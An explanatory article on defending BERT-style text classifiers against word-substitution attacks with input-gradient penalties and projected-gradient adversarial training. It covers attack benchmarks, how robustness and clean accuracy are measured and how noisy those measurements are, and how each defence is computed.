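# Input-gradient penalties and projected-gradient adversarial training for text classifiers, and what they cost in clean accuracy

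## Text classifiers, word-substitution attacks and the measures of success

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text a label from a fixed list. Text classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative, filter spam and flag abusive comments. Many are transformer encoders, neural networks that process all the words of a text together. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018 and which researchers usually use to study robustness. These classifiers do well on ordinary text but often do badly on text that someone has reworded to mislead them. Swapping a word or two for near-synonyms can turn a correct label into a wrong one, even though a human reader would label both versions alike. Researchers call the reworded text an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust to the extent that such rewording fails.

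Two kinds of training method try to make classifiers robust by working on embeddings, the numbers that represent words. An input-gradient penalty adds a term to the training objective that grows when small changes to the embeddings could sharply raise the classifier's error. Projected-gradient (PGD) adversarial training makes small changes to the embeddings in the direction that raises the error, then trains the classifier on the result. Researchers disagree about whether either method lowers accuracy on ordinary text, partly because the differences are often smaller than the measurement error.

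### From a sentence to a loss

BERT first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 (*BERT*, 2018). Common words are single tokens, and BERT splits rarer ones into pieces. For example, "scrolling" becomes "scroll" and a continuation piece, "ing" (*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, 2020). BERT adds a special classification token at the front, then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the base-sized model), in a table learned during training.

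Twelve transformer layers update these vectors, each adding information from the tokens on both sides, so the vector for "thin" differs between "the plot is thin" and "the soup is thin". The final vector of the classification token represents the whole text. A small output layer turns it into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. This takes a single pass through the network, which is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) counts such encoders among the tools for fast decisions.

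The loss measures how far the output falls short. For one sentence it is L = −ln p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.90 means a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.50 means a loss of 0.693. Fine-tuning, the training stage that turns a general BERT into a classifier, adjusts all the model's weights to lower the average loss over labelled examples, and for that it needs the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. Carrying the same calculation one step further back yields the input gradient, the gradient with respect to the embeddings:

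gᵢ = ∂L/∂eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of token i. The vector gᵢ has the same dimension as eᵢ and points in the direction that increases the loss fastest.

In a simplified example, each word embedding has two numbers, and a classifier gives the sentence "a dull film" its correct label, "negative", with probability 0.90. The input gradient g of the loss is (0.8, −0.6) at "dull" and (0.02, 0.01) at "a". A small shift δ in a word's embedding changes the loss by about g·δ. Shifting "dull" by (0.08, −0.06), which has length 0.1, raises the loss by about 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.10 and lowers the probability of "negative" to about 0.81. A shift of the same length at right angles, (0.06, 0.08), barely changes the loss. At "a", no shift of that length adds more than about 0.002. The length of the gradient is the maximum rate at which the loss can increase as the embedding moves. A gradient penalty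 reduces this length, while PGD adversarial training shifts embeddings in the gradient's direction.

### A pixel can move slightly, a word cannot

Research on adversarial examples developed mainly around images, where small changes are easy to make. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small network on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let an attacker change every pixel by at most ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Accuracy fell from 98.63% with no attack to 97.67% at ε = 0.02, 84.62% at 0.10, 60.20% at 0.15 and 1.72% at 0.30. The attacker can choose any ε in this range, including values that make the change too faint for a viewer to notice.

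Text has no such scale. The vocabulary holds 30,000 entries and nothing lies between "dull" and "dreary"; replacing one with the other moves the embedding by the whole distance between them, perhaps much too far for the estimate g·δ to hold. The change is also in plain view. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, observed that two different sequences of words are never indistinguishable, so text needs some other standard for an acceptable change. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, named the technical obstacle: an attacker can compute a helpful shift in embedding space but has no direct way to carry it back to a token. (The defences meet the same obstacle from the other side, since the shifted embeddings they train on mostly match no word.)

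Attackers therefore search among whole-word replacements. If each word of a 20-word sentence has 50 substitutes, the sentence has 51²⁰, or roughly 10³⁴, possible versions, including the original. That is too many to try, so practical attacks use shortcuts. When such an attack fails, a successful rewording may still exist, which is one reason measured robustness can mislead.

### What the attacks change and what they must preserve

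Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, put the attacker's task formally. Given a classifier f and a text x with true label y, the attacker looks for a text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and Sim(x, x′) ≥ s

where Sim scores similarity of meaning from 0 to 1 and s is the lowest acceptable score. In a word-substitution attack, x′ differs from x only in that near-synonyms stand in for some of its words. One swap can be enough. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, show a BERT-based classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence and "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100%. A character-level attack misspells words in ways that a reader can easily undo. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, consider such attacks effective but easy for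 a spell-checker to catch.

Three attacks have become standard tests. TextFooler, introduced by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces words with near-synonyms. TextBugger combines misspellings with word replacements; Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) reported in *TextBugger* that it fooled Amazon's commercial text-analysis service on every film review they tried. BAE uses a BERT model to propose words that fit the surrounding sentence, and it can insert words as well as replace them. All three can run using only the classifier's output scores. The TextAttack software library includes all three, so different laboratories can apply the same attacks.

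An attack is valid only if the altered text still deserves its original label. Jin and colleagues required that people give both versions the same label, that the meaning stay the same, and that the new text be fluent. Their raters' labels for original and altered film reviews agreed in 92% of cases, and the average similarity score was 0.91 out of 1. In their re-evaluation, Morris and colleagues asked more specifically whether the changes preserved the meaning, and TextFooler averaged 3.28 on a scale where 4 means "agree". The wording of the question probably explains much of the gap, because two sentences that differ in one word look similar even when that word determines the sentiment. One of TextFooler's successful attacks changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on meaning and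 grammar, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators also found attacked sentences harder to label than the originals. Across three datasets, they identified the correct sentiment for 90% to 96% of the original sentences, 84% to 85% of those in which BAE had replaced words, and 79% to 83% of those altered by TextFooler. Some of the texts counted as classifier errors therefore no longer have a clear label, and a defence should not be expected to recover the original label for all of them.

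The limits on the attacker also affect the scores. Without a cap on how many words can change, some attacks replace every word. In comparing defences, Li and colleagues allowed at most 50 substitutes per word, required a similarity of at least 0.84, and let the attacker change no more than 30% of the words in a news item or 10% in a long film review. Under these rules, an undefended BERT attacked by TextFooler kept 19.1% accuracy on AG News, a set of news items on four topics. Jin and colleagues, who did not cap the share of words changed, had reported 12.5% on the same dataset. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the caps alone would make the accuracy measured by Li and colleagues higher. A score from one paper is therefore a poor baseline for a defence tested in another.

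### Three measures from one table

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker has tried to change its predictions. Attack success rate is the share of attacked examples on which the attacker turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. The invented results below are enough to compute all three. The attacker skips sentences 3 and 8 because the classifier already mislabels them.

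| Sentence | True label | Prediction before attack | Prediction after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | positive | negative |
| 2 | negative | negative | negative |
| 3 | positive | negative | (no attack) |
| 4 | negative | negative | positive |
| 5 | positive | positive | positive |
| 6 | negative | negative | positive |
| 7 | positive | positive | negative |
| 8 | negative | positive | (no attack) |
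| 9 | positive | positive | positive |
| 10 | negative | negative | positive |

Before the attack 8 of 10 predictions are correct, a clean accuracy of 80%. Afterwards sentences 2, 5 and 9 remain, so accuracy under attack is 3 in 10, or 30%. The attacker tried 8 sentences and flipped 5, for a success rate of 62.5%. When all the figures come from the same examples, one formula links them:

attack success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack ÷ clean accuracy)

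Published results match the formula. For example, for an LSTM, an older type of network, on Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, Jin and colleagues report 96.0% accuracy before the attack, 2.1% after it and a success rate of 97.8%.

An attack success rate means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it, because clean accuracy is the denominator and a drop in it can lower the rate. Suppose a defence only made the classifier wrong on the unaltered sentences 1 and 4. Clean accuracy would drop to 60% and accuracy under attack would stay at 30%, yet the success rate would fall from 62.5% to 50%. The *TextAttack* results show a milder version of this effect. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on sentences that TextFooler had altered, a form of word-level adversarial training. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.23% to 29.63%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.30% to 61.85%. The success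 rate therefore fell from 97.1% to 52.1%. Had clean accuracy stayed at 77.30%, the rate would have fallen only to 61.7%, so nearly 10 points of the apparent gain came from the loss of clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy is also measured only on test examples from the same distribution as the training data. For a classifier trained on film reviews, that means other film reviews. Its accuracy on restaurant reviews or tweets is out-of-distribution accuracy, because those texts, though nobody has tampered with them, differ from the training data in vocabulary and subject matter. A defence could raise one figure and lower the other, so a study that finds better transfer to new kinds of text does not show how clean accuracy changed.

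### How much a one-point difference proves

Any accuracy comes from a finite set of examples, and a different sample from the same source would generally give a different value, as *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) points out. For an accuracy p on n examples, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the standard error, the typical size of that variation, as

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, is a popular test for sentiment classifiers. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, list 872 sentences in its validation set and 1,821 in its test set. At 92% accuracy on the validation set, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08/872) = 0.0092, or about 0.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 90.2% to 93.8%. At the same accuracy on the test set, the standard error is still 0.6 points. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises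 against this formula below a few hundred examples, where it becomes unreliable, and finds that the Wilson interval performs well there.

One point on 872 sentences is about nine sentences. Testing two classifiers on the same sentences makes the difference in their accuracy somewhat less noisy than testing them on separate samples, because both face the same easy and hard cases, but a one-point difference is still unreliable. If the defended model alone is right on 16 sentences and the undefended model alone is right on 25, the difference is 1.0 point with a standard error of √41/872, or about 0.7 points, so chance alone could easily produce it. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. For several tasks in GLUE, a popular collection of language tests, the test sets are so small that most attempted comparisons with the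 best models lack the statistical power to detect a real improvement.

Gains in robustness are much easier to establish than changes in clean accuracy, because they tend to be large. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, adding adversarial examples to the training data raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 19.1% to 38.6%. The standard error of such figures is at most about 1.5 points on a sample of 1,000 texts, the number that Jin and colleagues attacked per dataset. Clean accuracy in the same comparison fell from 94.5% to 94.4%, a change smaller than the standard error of 0.26 points for the full AG News test set of about 7,600 items. The same experiment can therefore establish that a defence works against an attack without establishing whether it lowers accuracy on ordinary text.

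Accuracy also varies between training runs, which the formula above does not account for. The random seed used in fine-tuning determines the output layer's starting values and the order of the training examples, so each seed produces a slightly different classifier. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points for that reason alone, however large the test set. Reducing this variation requires training with several seeds and averaging the results.

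## How an input-gradient penalty is computed on a transformer

Gradient penalties are older than research on adversarial examples. Drucker and LeCun introduced them in *Improving Generalization Performance Using Double Backpropagation* (1992) to improve accuracy on new data. According to Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, slow hardware and the need to derive gradients by hand limited Drucker and LeCun to networks with two hidden layers. Several groups rediscovered the idea once software could differentiate a network automatically. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested it as a defence against adversarial examples in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. They worked with images, but on a transformer the penalty applies to the embeddings instead of the pixels.

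### One training step

For a text of n tokens with loss L and input gradients g₁, …, gₙ, training minimises

L + λ(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖gₙ‖²)

averaged over the training examples. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the earlier example of "a dull film", the squared length of the gradient is 1.0 at "dull" and 0.0005 at "a". If the gradient at "film" is (0.1, 0.2), it contributes another 0.05. With λ = 0.1 the penalty therefore adds about 0.105 to a loss of 0.105, which doubles the total.

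One training step runs as follows.

1. A forward pass turns the embeddings into class scores and a loss, as in ordinary fine-tuning.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. The software keeps a record of every operation in this pass.
3. The program squares the entries of that gradient, adds them up, multiplies by λ and adds the result to the loss.
4. A second backward pass differentiates this total with respect to the weights, going back through the recorded operations of step 2.
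5. The optimiser updates the weights.

The two backward passes give double backpropagation its name. Writing g for all the input gradients together and θ for the weights, the second pass computes

∇θ L + 2λ(∂g/∂θ)ᵀg

The first term is the ordinary training gradient. The second contains ∂g/∂θ, a matrix of second derivatives, because g is itself a derivative and is differentiated again with respect to the weights. For a 128-token text in the base-sized BERT, that matrix would have 98,304 rows and about 110 million columns. Automatic differentiation computes its product with g without constructing the matrix.

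A classifier with a single weight w and a one-number embedding e shows what this second derivative does. Let the probability of the correct label be p = 1/(1 + exp(−we)), with e = 1. The input gradient is −w(1 − p), so the penalty is w²(1 − p)². Raising w makes the score more sensitive to the embedding, but it also raises p and so shrinks the factor 1 − p. The derivative of the penalty with respect to w combines the two effects:

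2w(1 − p)²(1 − wp)

At w = 1, where p is 0.73, the derivative is +0.039, so the penalty pushes the weight down. At w = 2, where p is 0.88, the derivative is −0.043, so the penalty pushes the weight up. For any positive w, the label changes only if the embedding moves from 1 past 0. In this small model, the penalty can therefore fall towards zero without making the classifier any harder to attack.

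The second backward pass takes extra time and memory. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that it slightly more than doubled the training time per batch on small image networks, and their results suggested that penalised models may also need more batches to converge. Their version of adversarial training, with one gradient step per example, took closer to three times as long as ordinary training. Memory use rises because the software has to keep the operations of the first backward pass, which ordinary training can discard as it goes. Ross and Doshi-Velez also warned that software does not always support second derivatives for every operation. This can be a problem with transformers, since fast attention routines often come with a hand-written first derivative and no second one, and the user must then switch to a slower version. The penalty is computed only during training, so the finished classifier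 runs as fast as an undefended one.

### Finite differences in place of second derivatives

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, avoid the second derivative by measuring the slope of the loss directly. They move the input a short distance h in the direction of its gradient and see how much the loss rises. With x for the input, ℓ(x) for its loss and d = ∇ℓ(x)/‖∇ℓ(x)‖ for the gradient's direction, the estimate is

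‖∇ℓ(x)‖² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x))/h)²

A first backward pass finds d, which the program then treats as a constant. A second forward pass computes the loss at x + hd, and an ordinary backward pass through the right-hand side gives the gradient for the weights. When h is small, treating d as constant doesn't make this gradient less accurate, because d is a unit vector and can only change direction, and a slight turn away from the steepest direction has no first-order effect on the slope.

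In the one-weight classifier at w = 1, the loss is 0.3133 at e = 1 and 0.3160 at e = 0.99. With h = 0.01, the value Finlay and Oberman used, the estimated penalty is 0.0729, while the exact value is 0.0723. The estimate is slightly high because the loss is curved. Finlay and Oberman consider this error useful because training on the estimate also penalizes upward curvature in the loss near the training example.

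They found finite differences roughly 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for handwritten digits and roughly 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised training time from 2.1 to 5.2 hours, while adversarial training with seven gradient steps took 11 to 12 hours. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, training took about 33 hours with the penalty and 20 without it.

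BERT fine-tuning normally uses dropout, which switches off a random tenth of the activations in each forward pass, so the same activations must be off in both evaluations of the loss. If dropout alone made the two losses differ by 0.02, dividing by h = 0.01 would produce a false slope of 2, more than seven times the true slope in the example. Rounding can also distort the slope. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, neighbouring values near 0.3 are about 0.002 apart, so most of a difference of 0.0027 may disappear. The loss difference therefore needs a more precise format or a larger h.

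### Loss gradient, class scores and hidden layers

A penalty can also act on the class scores, before the softmax. Their derivatives form the Jacobian J, a matrix with one row per class and one column per input number. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalise its squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of its squared entries. Varga and colleagues showed how the loss gradient depends on the same matrix:

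g = Jᵀ(q − y)

Here q is the vector of predicted probabilities, and y is a vector with 1 for the true label and 0 for every other label. When the classifier is confident and correct, q nearly equals y, so the loss gradient is almost zero even when J is large.

With two classes, the length of the loss gradient is (1 − p) times the length of the margin's gradient, where the margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other class. Suppose that the margin falls linearly, by 5 for each unit the embedding of "dull" moves in the worst direction, and that the other words have no influence. The table compares four levels of confidence.

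| Probability of correct label | Margin | Length of loss gradient | Squared length | Shift that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.92 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 1.38 |

The class scores are equally sensitive in all four rows, and if their two gradients are equal and opposite, the squared Frobenius norm of J is 12.5 in each. Between the second row and the last, the loss-gradient penalty falls by a factor of 10,000, while the shift needed to change the label only about triples. If replacing "dull" with a near-synonym moves its embedding 1.5 units in the worst direction, then at a probability of 0.999 the rise in loss estimated from the loss gradient is 0.0075. The actual rise is about 1.03, because the margin falls by 7.5 and the probability of the correct label drops to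 0.36.

The loss gradient is still useful. It is large for examples that the classifier gets wrong or only narrowly right, which are the easiest to attack, and it takes one extra backward pass regardless of the number of classes. But fine-tuned classifiers are often very confident on their training examples, so the penalty can shrink while the class scores remain sensitive to the input. Varga and colleagues suspected that this made λ hard to tune. The best value in their experiments was 50 on 2,000 handwritten digits, 1 on 2,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and 0.01 in single runs on all of CIFAR-10. Their penalty on the class scores was much less sensitive to the choice of λ.

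The rule for choosing λ can also reduce clean accuracy. Ross and Doshi-Velez picked the value that gave the best accuracy under attack among models that were at least 97% as accurate as normal on unaltered validation images. They noted that accuracy on normal images usually differed little, but their rule allowed a drop of about three points.

They also tried replacing the true label with equal probabilities for all classes, which they called certainty sensitivity. Every entry of y in the formula above then has the same value, so the gradient does not vanish when the classifier is confident. This version gave slightly lower accuracy under attack than double backpropagation and sometimes made training unstable. A penalty on the Jacobian of the probabilities still fades when one class dominates, because the softmax flattens out.

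A model can also lower a Jacobian penalty without changing any predicted label, by shrinking its class scores. Halving every score cuts the squared norm of J to a quarter. The ordinary loss works against this, since smaller scores mean less confident predictions, and the balance again depends on λ.

### Estimating a Jacobian norm with random vectors

Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per class, which would be prohibitive for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues estimate the norm with random vectors instead. Let z be the vector of C class scores, and let v be a random direction of length 1 in the same space. The product v·z is a single number, so one backward pass gives its gradient, vᵀJ, and on average

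‖J‖² = C × (mean of ‖vᵀJ‖²)

If J has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), its squared norm is 10. The direction (1, 0) gives an estimate of 2 × 9 = 18, and (0, 1) gives 2 × 1 = 2. The average estimate over all directions is exactly 10. Leaving out the factor C would have the same effect as dividing λ by C, so the same λ would give a weaker penalty on a four-class task than on a two-class one.

A single estimate can be far off, but the errors partly cancel across a batch. Hoffman and colleagues found that one random vector per image worked nearly as well as the exact calculation with batches of 100 digit images. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual on that small network, and about twice as long on the slowest one they tried. Batches of 16 or 32 texts are common when fine-tuning BERT, and at 16 the error would be about 2.5 times as large as at 100. For a classifier with two classes, though, the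 exact norm takes only two backward passes, so random vectors save little computation. Training with them also still requires the second differentiation, to compute how each weight changes the estimate.

The random vectors can instead lie in the input space, which lets the estimate leave out selected directions. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) describes this approach and leaves out the direction of the input itself. On text, the same approach could leave out any token that an attacker cannot change.

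*From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2024) applies Jacobian penalties to the hidden layers of BERT and of two families of text-generating models, OPT and LLaMA-2. Its method, JacHess, treats the token embeddings as the input and penalises how strongly each layer's output depends on them. It has to use random estimates of this dependence because one BERT layer produces 98,304 numbers for a 128-token text. JacHess also penalises the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, for a random subset of output dimensions in each batch, so training involves third derivatives.

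Jukić and Šnajder weight each layer's penalty by applying a softmax to the negatives of the pre-trained model's Jacobian norms. For three layers with norms of 1, 2 and 3, the relative weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The most sensitive layer gets the weakest penalty, which is meant to preserve how smoothness varies across the pre-trained model's layers. Since a Jacobian does not depend on a label, JacHess can also run on unlabelled text, alternating with ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples.

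The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian adds up sensitivity in all directions, while the spectral norm measures sensitivity in the worst direction, which is the one an attacker looks for. *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization* (2022) proposes a faster way to penalise the spectral norm. For a two-class text classifier, the choice of norm hardly matters, because the Jacobian has two rows and its Frobenius norm is therefore at most 1.41 times its spectral norm.

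### Choices peculiar to text

Texts vary in length and can contain tokens that an attacker cannot change, whereas fixed-size images all have the same number of inputs, and an attacker can change any of them. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple version of the penalty for BERT. It treats the text as a matrix with one row per token and penalises the Euclidean norm of the loss gradient over the whole matrix. Because the norm is not squared, the penalty pushes the gradient towards zero equally hard however small the gradient becomes, while a squared penalty would weaken. The full method takes 2.1 times the normal training time, but it also includes a form of adversarial training and a further training objective, so this figure does not measure the time added by the penalty alone.

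The penalty needs a separate gradient for each occurrence of a word, rather than the gradient for the word's entry in the embedding table. If "dull" appears twice, the entry's gradient is the sum of the gradients for the two occurrences, which may partly cancel. BERT adds vectors for position and text segment to each token's vector, then applies layer normalisation, which rescales each sum to a standard mean and spread. The gradient is the same whether it is taken with respect to the token's vector or the sum, but it differs with respect to the normalised output.

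BERT normalises the sum of its embeddings, so the penalty depends on their scale. Doubling all the summed vectors leaves BERT's output practically unchanged, but it halves the input gradient and cuts the squared penalty to a quarter. The distance between "dull" and "dreary" also doubles, so replacing one with the other has the same effect on the output as before. Freezing the embedding table stops fine-tuning from lowering the penalty this way. Even then, a λ tuned on one model may be much too strong or too weak for another whose embeddings have a different typical length.

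Padding tokens fill out short texts so that every text in a batch has the same length. BERT's attention mask stops real tokens from attending to padding, so the loss gradient at padding positions is zero and adds nothing to the sum in an input-gradient penalty. That sum should not be divided by the padded length, because the penalty on a text would then depend on the longest text in its batch. A hidden-layer penalty should leave out the outputs at padding positions, because they still depend on the real words.

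The classification token and the separator that BERT puts at the end of a text affect the loss, but a word-substitution attack cannot replace them. Including them in the penalty makes the classifier less sensitive to changes that no such attacker can make, which may lower accuracy. The formula of Li, He and colleagues treats these tokens like ordinary words. A defence aimed only at word substitution could set the special tokens' gradients to zero before computing the penalty.

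The squared norm adds up over tokens, so the penalty depends on sentence length. It also doesn't distinguish between a text of twenty words whose gradients each have norm 0.1 and one in which a single word has a gradient of norm 0.45 and the other nineteen have none, since both total about 0.2. By the linear estimate, an attacker who may change one word can do 4.5 times as much damage to the second text. Averaging over tokens makes this worse for long texts, since one sensitive word among 200 then counts for a tenth as much as one among 20. Finlay and Oberman recommend matching the norm of the gradient to the limits on the attacker. That would mean penalising the largest ‖gᵢ‖ if the attacker may change one word, or the sum of the ‖gᵢ‖ if every word may move by the same amount.

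Transformers are better suited to these penalties than many image networks in one respect. The common ReLU activation outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink. Varga and colleagues pointed out that in a network built only from ReLU and linear layers, the Jacobian stays constant until some unit switches on or off, and then jumps. The jumps caused no trouble in their experiments, but a Jacobian penalty on such a network has no gradient with respect to the biases, the constants added in each layer. BERT uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape whose second derivative is about 0.8 at zero, and its attention layers are also smooth, so the penalty changes gradually as the weights change.

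Finlay and Oberman warned that a ReLU network's loss can rise steeply a short distance from a point where its gradient is small. A smooth activation removes the kinks but not the curvature, so the loss can still rise sharply over the distance of a whole-word swap.

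## How projected-gradient adversarial training works on text

A gradient penalty depends on the slope of the loss at the original embeddings. Projected gradient descent (PGD) adversarial training moves the embeddings some distance to increase the loss, then trains on the loss at the new position, so the curvature along the way also affects training. The search is called "descent" because the name comes from optimisation, where the aim is usually to lower a function.

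### The objective and the training loop

Let X be the matrix of a text's token embeddings, y its label and θ the model's weights. The matrix δ has the same shape as X and holds the shift of every embedding. Training aims at

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, X + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training texts. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst allowed shift, and the outer minimum looks for weights that keep even this loss low. The norm is usually the Frobenius norm over the whole text, so all the tokens share one budget. The allowed shifts form a ball of radius ε.

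Neural networks rarely permit an exact solution, so the program approximates one for each batch of texts:

1. It looks up the embeddings X and draws a small random shift δ.
2. A forward and a backward pass at X + δ give g, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
3. The program divides g by its norm, multiplies the result by a step size α and adds it to δ.
4. If ‖δ‖ now exceeds ε, the program multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖. This projection returns the shift to the surface of the ball.
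5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken K gradient steps.
6. It computes the loss at X + δ, and an ordinary backward pass updates the weights.

The last step treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on the weights. This is valid when δ exactly maximizes the loss, because the gradient of the worst-case loss then equals the gradient of the loss at that δ. The method therefore needs no second derivatives, unlike double backpropagation, but it adds K forward and backward passes per batch.

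In the example of "a dull film", only the embedding of "dull" moves, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.1. If the random start is (0.04, 0.01) and the gradient there is (1.2, −0.9), dividing the gradient by its length, 1.5, gives (0.8, −0.6). The step therefore adds (0.08, −0.06), and the shift becomes (0.12, −0.05). Its length, 0.13, exceeds ε, so the projection shrinks the shift to (0.092, −0.038). If the gradient at this point is (0, −0.9), the next step moves the shift to (0.092, −0.138), which the projection shrinks to (0.055, −0.083). The single shift of 0.1 in the earlier example ended at (0.08, −0.06), whereas repeated steps can follow the gradient as its direction changes.

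When all three word embeddings can change, a step of 0.1 from the original embeddings moves the word with the largest gradient the most: "dull" shifts by 0.098, "film" by 0.022 and "a" by 0.002.

The random start makes the shifts differ from one pass over the data to the next, but by itself it hardly changes the loss. A 128-token text has 98,304 dimensions, so a random direction typically has only about 0.3% of its length along the gradient.

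After K steps of size α, the norm of δ is at most the norm of its random start plus Kα, so the projection has no effect when ε is at least that large. Li and colleagues drop the projection in two variants, PGD-K++ and FreeLB++, where only the step size and the number of steps limit the perturbation.

### From one step on an LSTM to several steps on BERT

*Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) brought adversarial training from images to text by shifting the word embeddings of an LSTM. The method takes one step of length ε from the original embeddings along the loss gradient g, δ = εg/‖g‖, and adds the loss at the shifted embeddings to the ordinary loss.

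A shift of fixed length matters less as the embeddings grow, so the model could make the perturbation insignificant by learning very large embeddings. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalised the embeddings. For each coordinate, they subtracted the mean over the vocabulary and divided by the standard deviation, weighting each word by its frequency in the training data.

The normalisation also makes ε easier to interpret. With every coordinate at variance 1, the 256-number embeddings used for film reviews have a root-mean-square length of 16. An average review of 239 words then has a total length of about 16 × √239, or 247. The learning curves for these reviews use ε = 5, about 2% of that total.

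Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) supplied the min-max formulation and the multi-step search in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They worked with images, limited how much each individual pixel could change, and trained the network only on the altered images.

To test whether the search comes close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The endpoints lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would also resist any other attack that relies on gradients. The conjecture covers only attacks within the allowed set of perturbations, not a word swap that moves an embedding outside the ball. The evidence also comes from searches that ran until the loss levelled off, whereas methods for text often take only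 about three steps.

*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applies multi-step adversarial training to the fine-tuning of BERT and similar transformers. It shifts only the token embeddings, not the position or segment embeddings. It also keeps the dropout pattern fixed throughout the search for a perturbation, as finite differences require.

Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they do not normalise the embeddings. BERT's layer normalisation doesn't solve the scale problem, because the shift is added before the normalisation. Fine-tuning is short and uses low learning rates, which probably limits how much the embeddings grow, but ε, like λ, may need retuning for each pre-trained model.

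### One name, several training losses

Methods that use nearly the same search can update the weights on different losses. Suppose the correct label of a text has probability 0.90 both at the original embeddings and after the random start, and this probability falls to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75 after one, two and three gradient steps. The table shows the loss each method would minimise, assuming two classes and the same shifts throughout.

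| Method | Training loss | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | Loss after the last step | 0.288 |
| Clean plus adversarial loss | Loss at the original embeddings plus loss after the last step | 0.393 |
| FreeLB | Mean of the losses at the random start, after one step and after two | 0.164 |
| TAVAT | The same mean, with additional token-level shifts | Depends on those shifts |
| Divergence methods such as SMART | Loss at the original embeddings plus λ times the change in predictions | 0.270 for λ = 1 |

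Papers use the name PGD for more than one of these losses. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, PGD-K is plain PGD, so its loss never includes the unaltered text. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) uses the name PGD-AT for the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. Training on the unaltered text as well should help preserve clean accuracy, so a result for one version is weak evidence about the other.

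The two versions also differ in how they search for δ. PGD-AT, as Altinisik and colleagues define it, adds a multiple of the raw gradient to δ without dividing by the gradient's norm. In the earlier table of confidence levels, the loss gradient had length 0.5 at a probability of 0.90 and 0.005 at 0.999, so a raw gradient step would be a hundred times shorter for the more confident prediction. A normalised step would have the same length for both. Raw steps may therefore hardly move texts that the classifier already labels confidently.

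FreeLB ("free large-batch") reduces the computation needed for the search. The backward pass that computes the embedding gradients can also compute the weight gradients with almost no extra work. Plain PGD discards the weight gradients computed during the search. FreeLB averages them over the K passes and then updates the weights once, as if each text had appeared in the batch K times with different shifts. An earlier method, FreeAT, updates the weights after every step, so each shift is computed using slightly older weights than the ones it is used to train.

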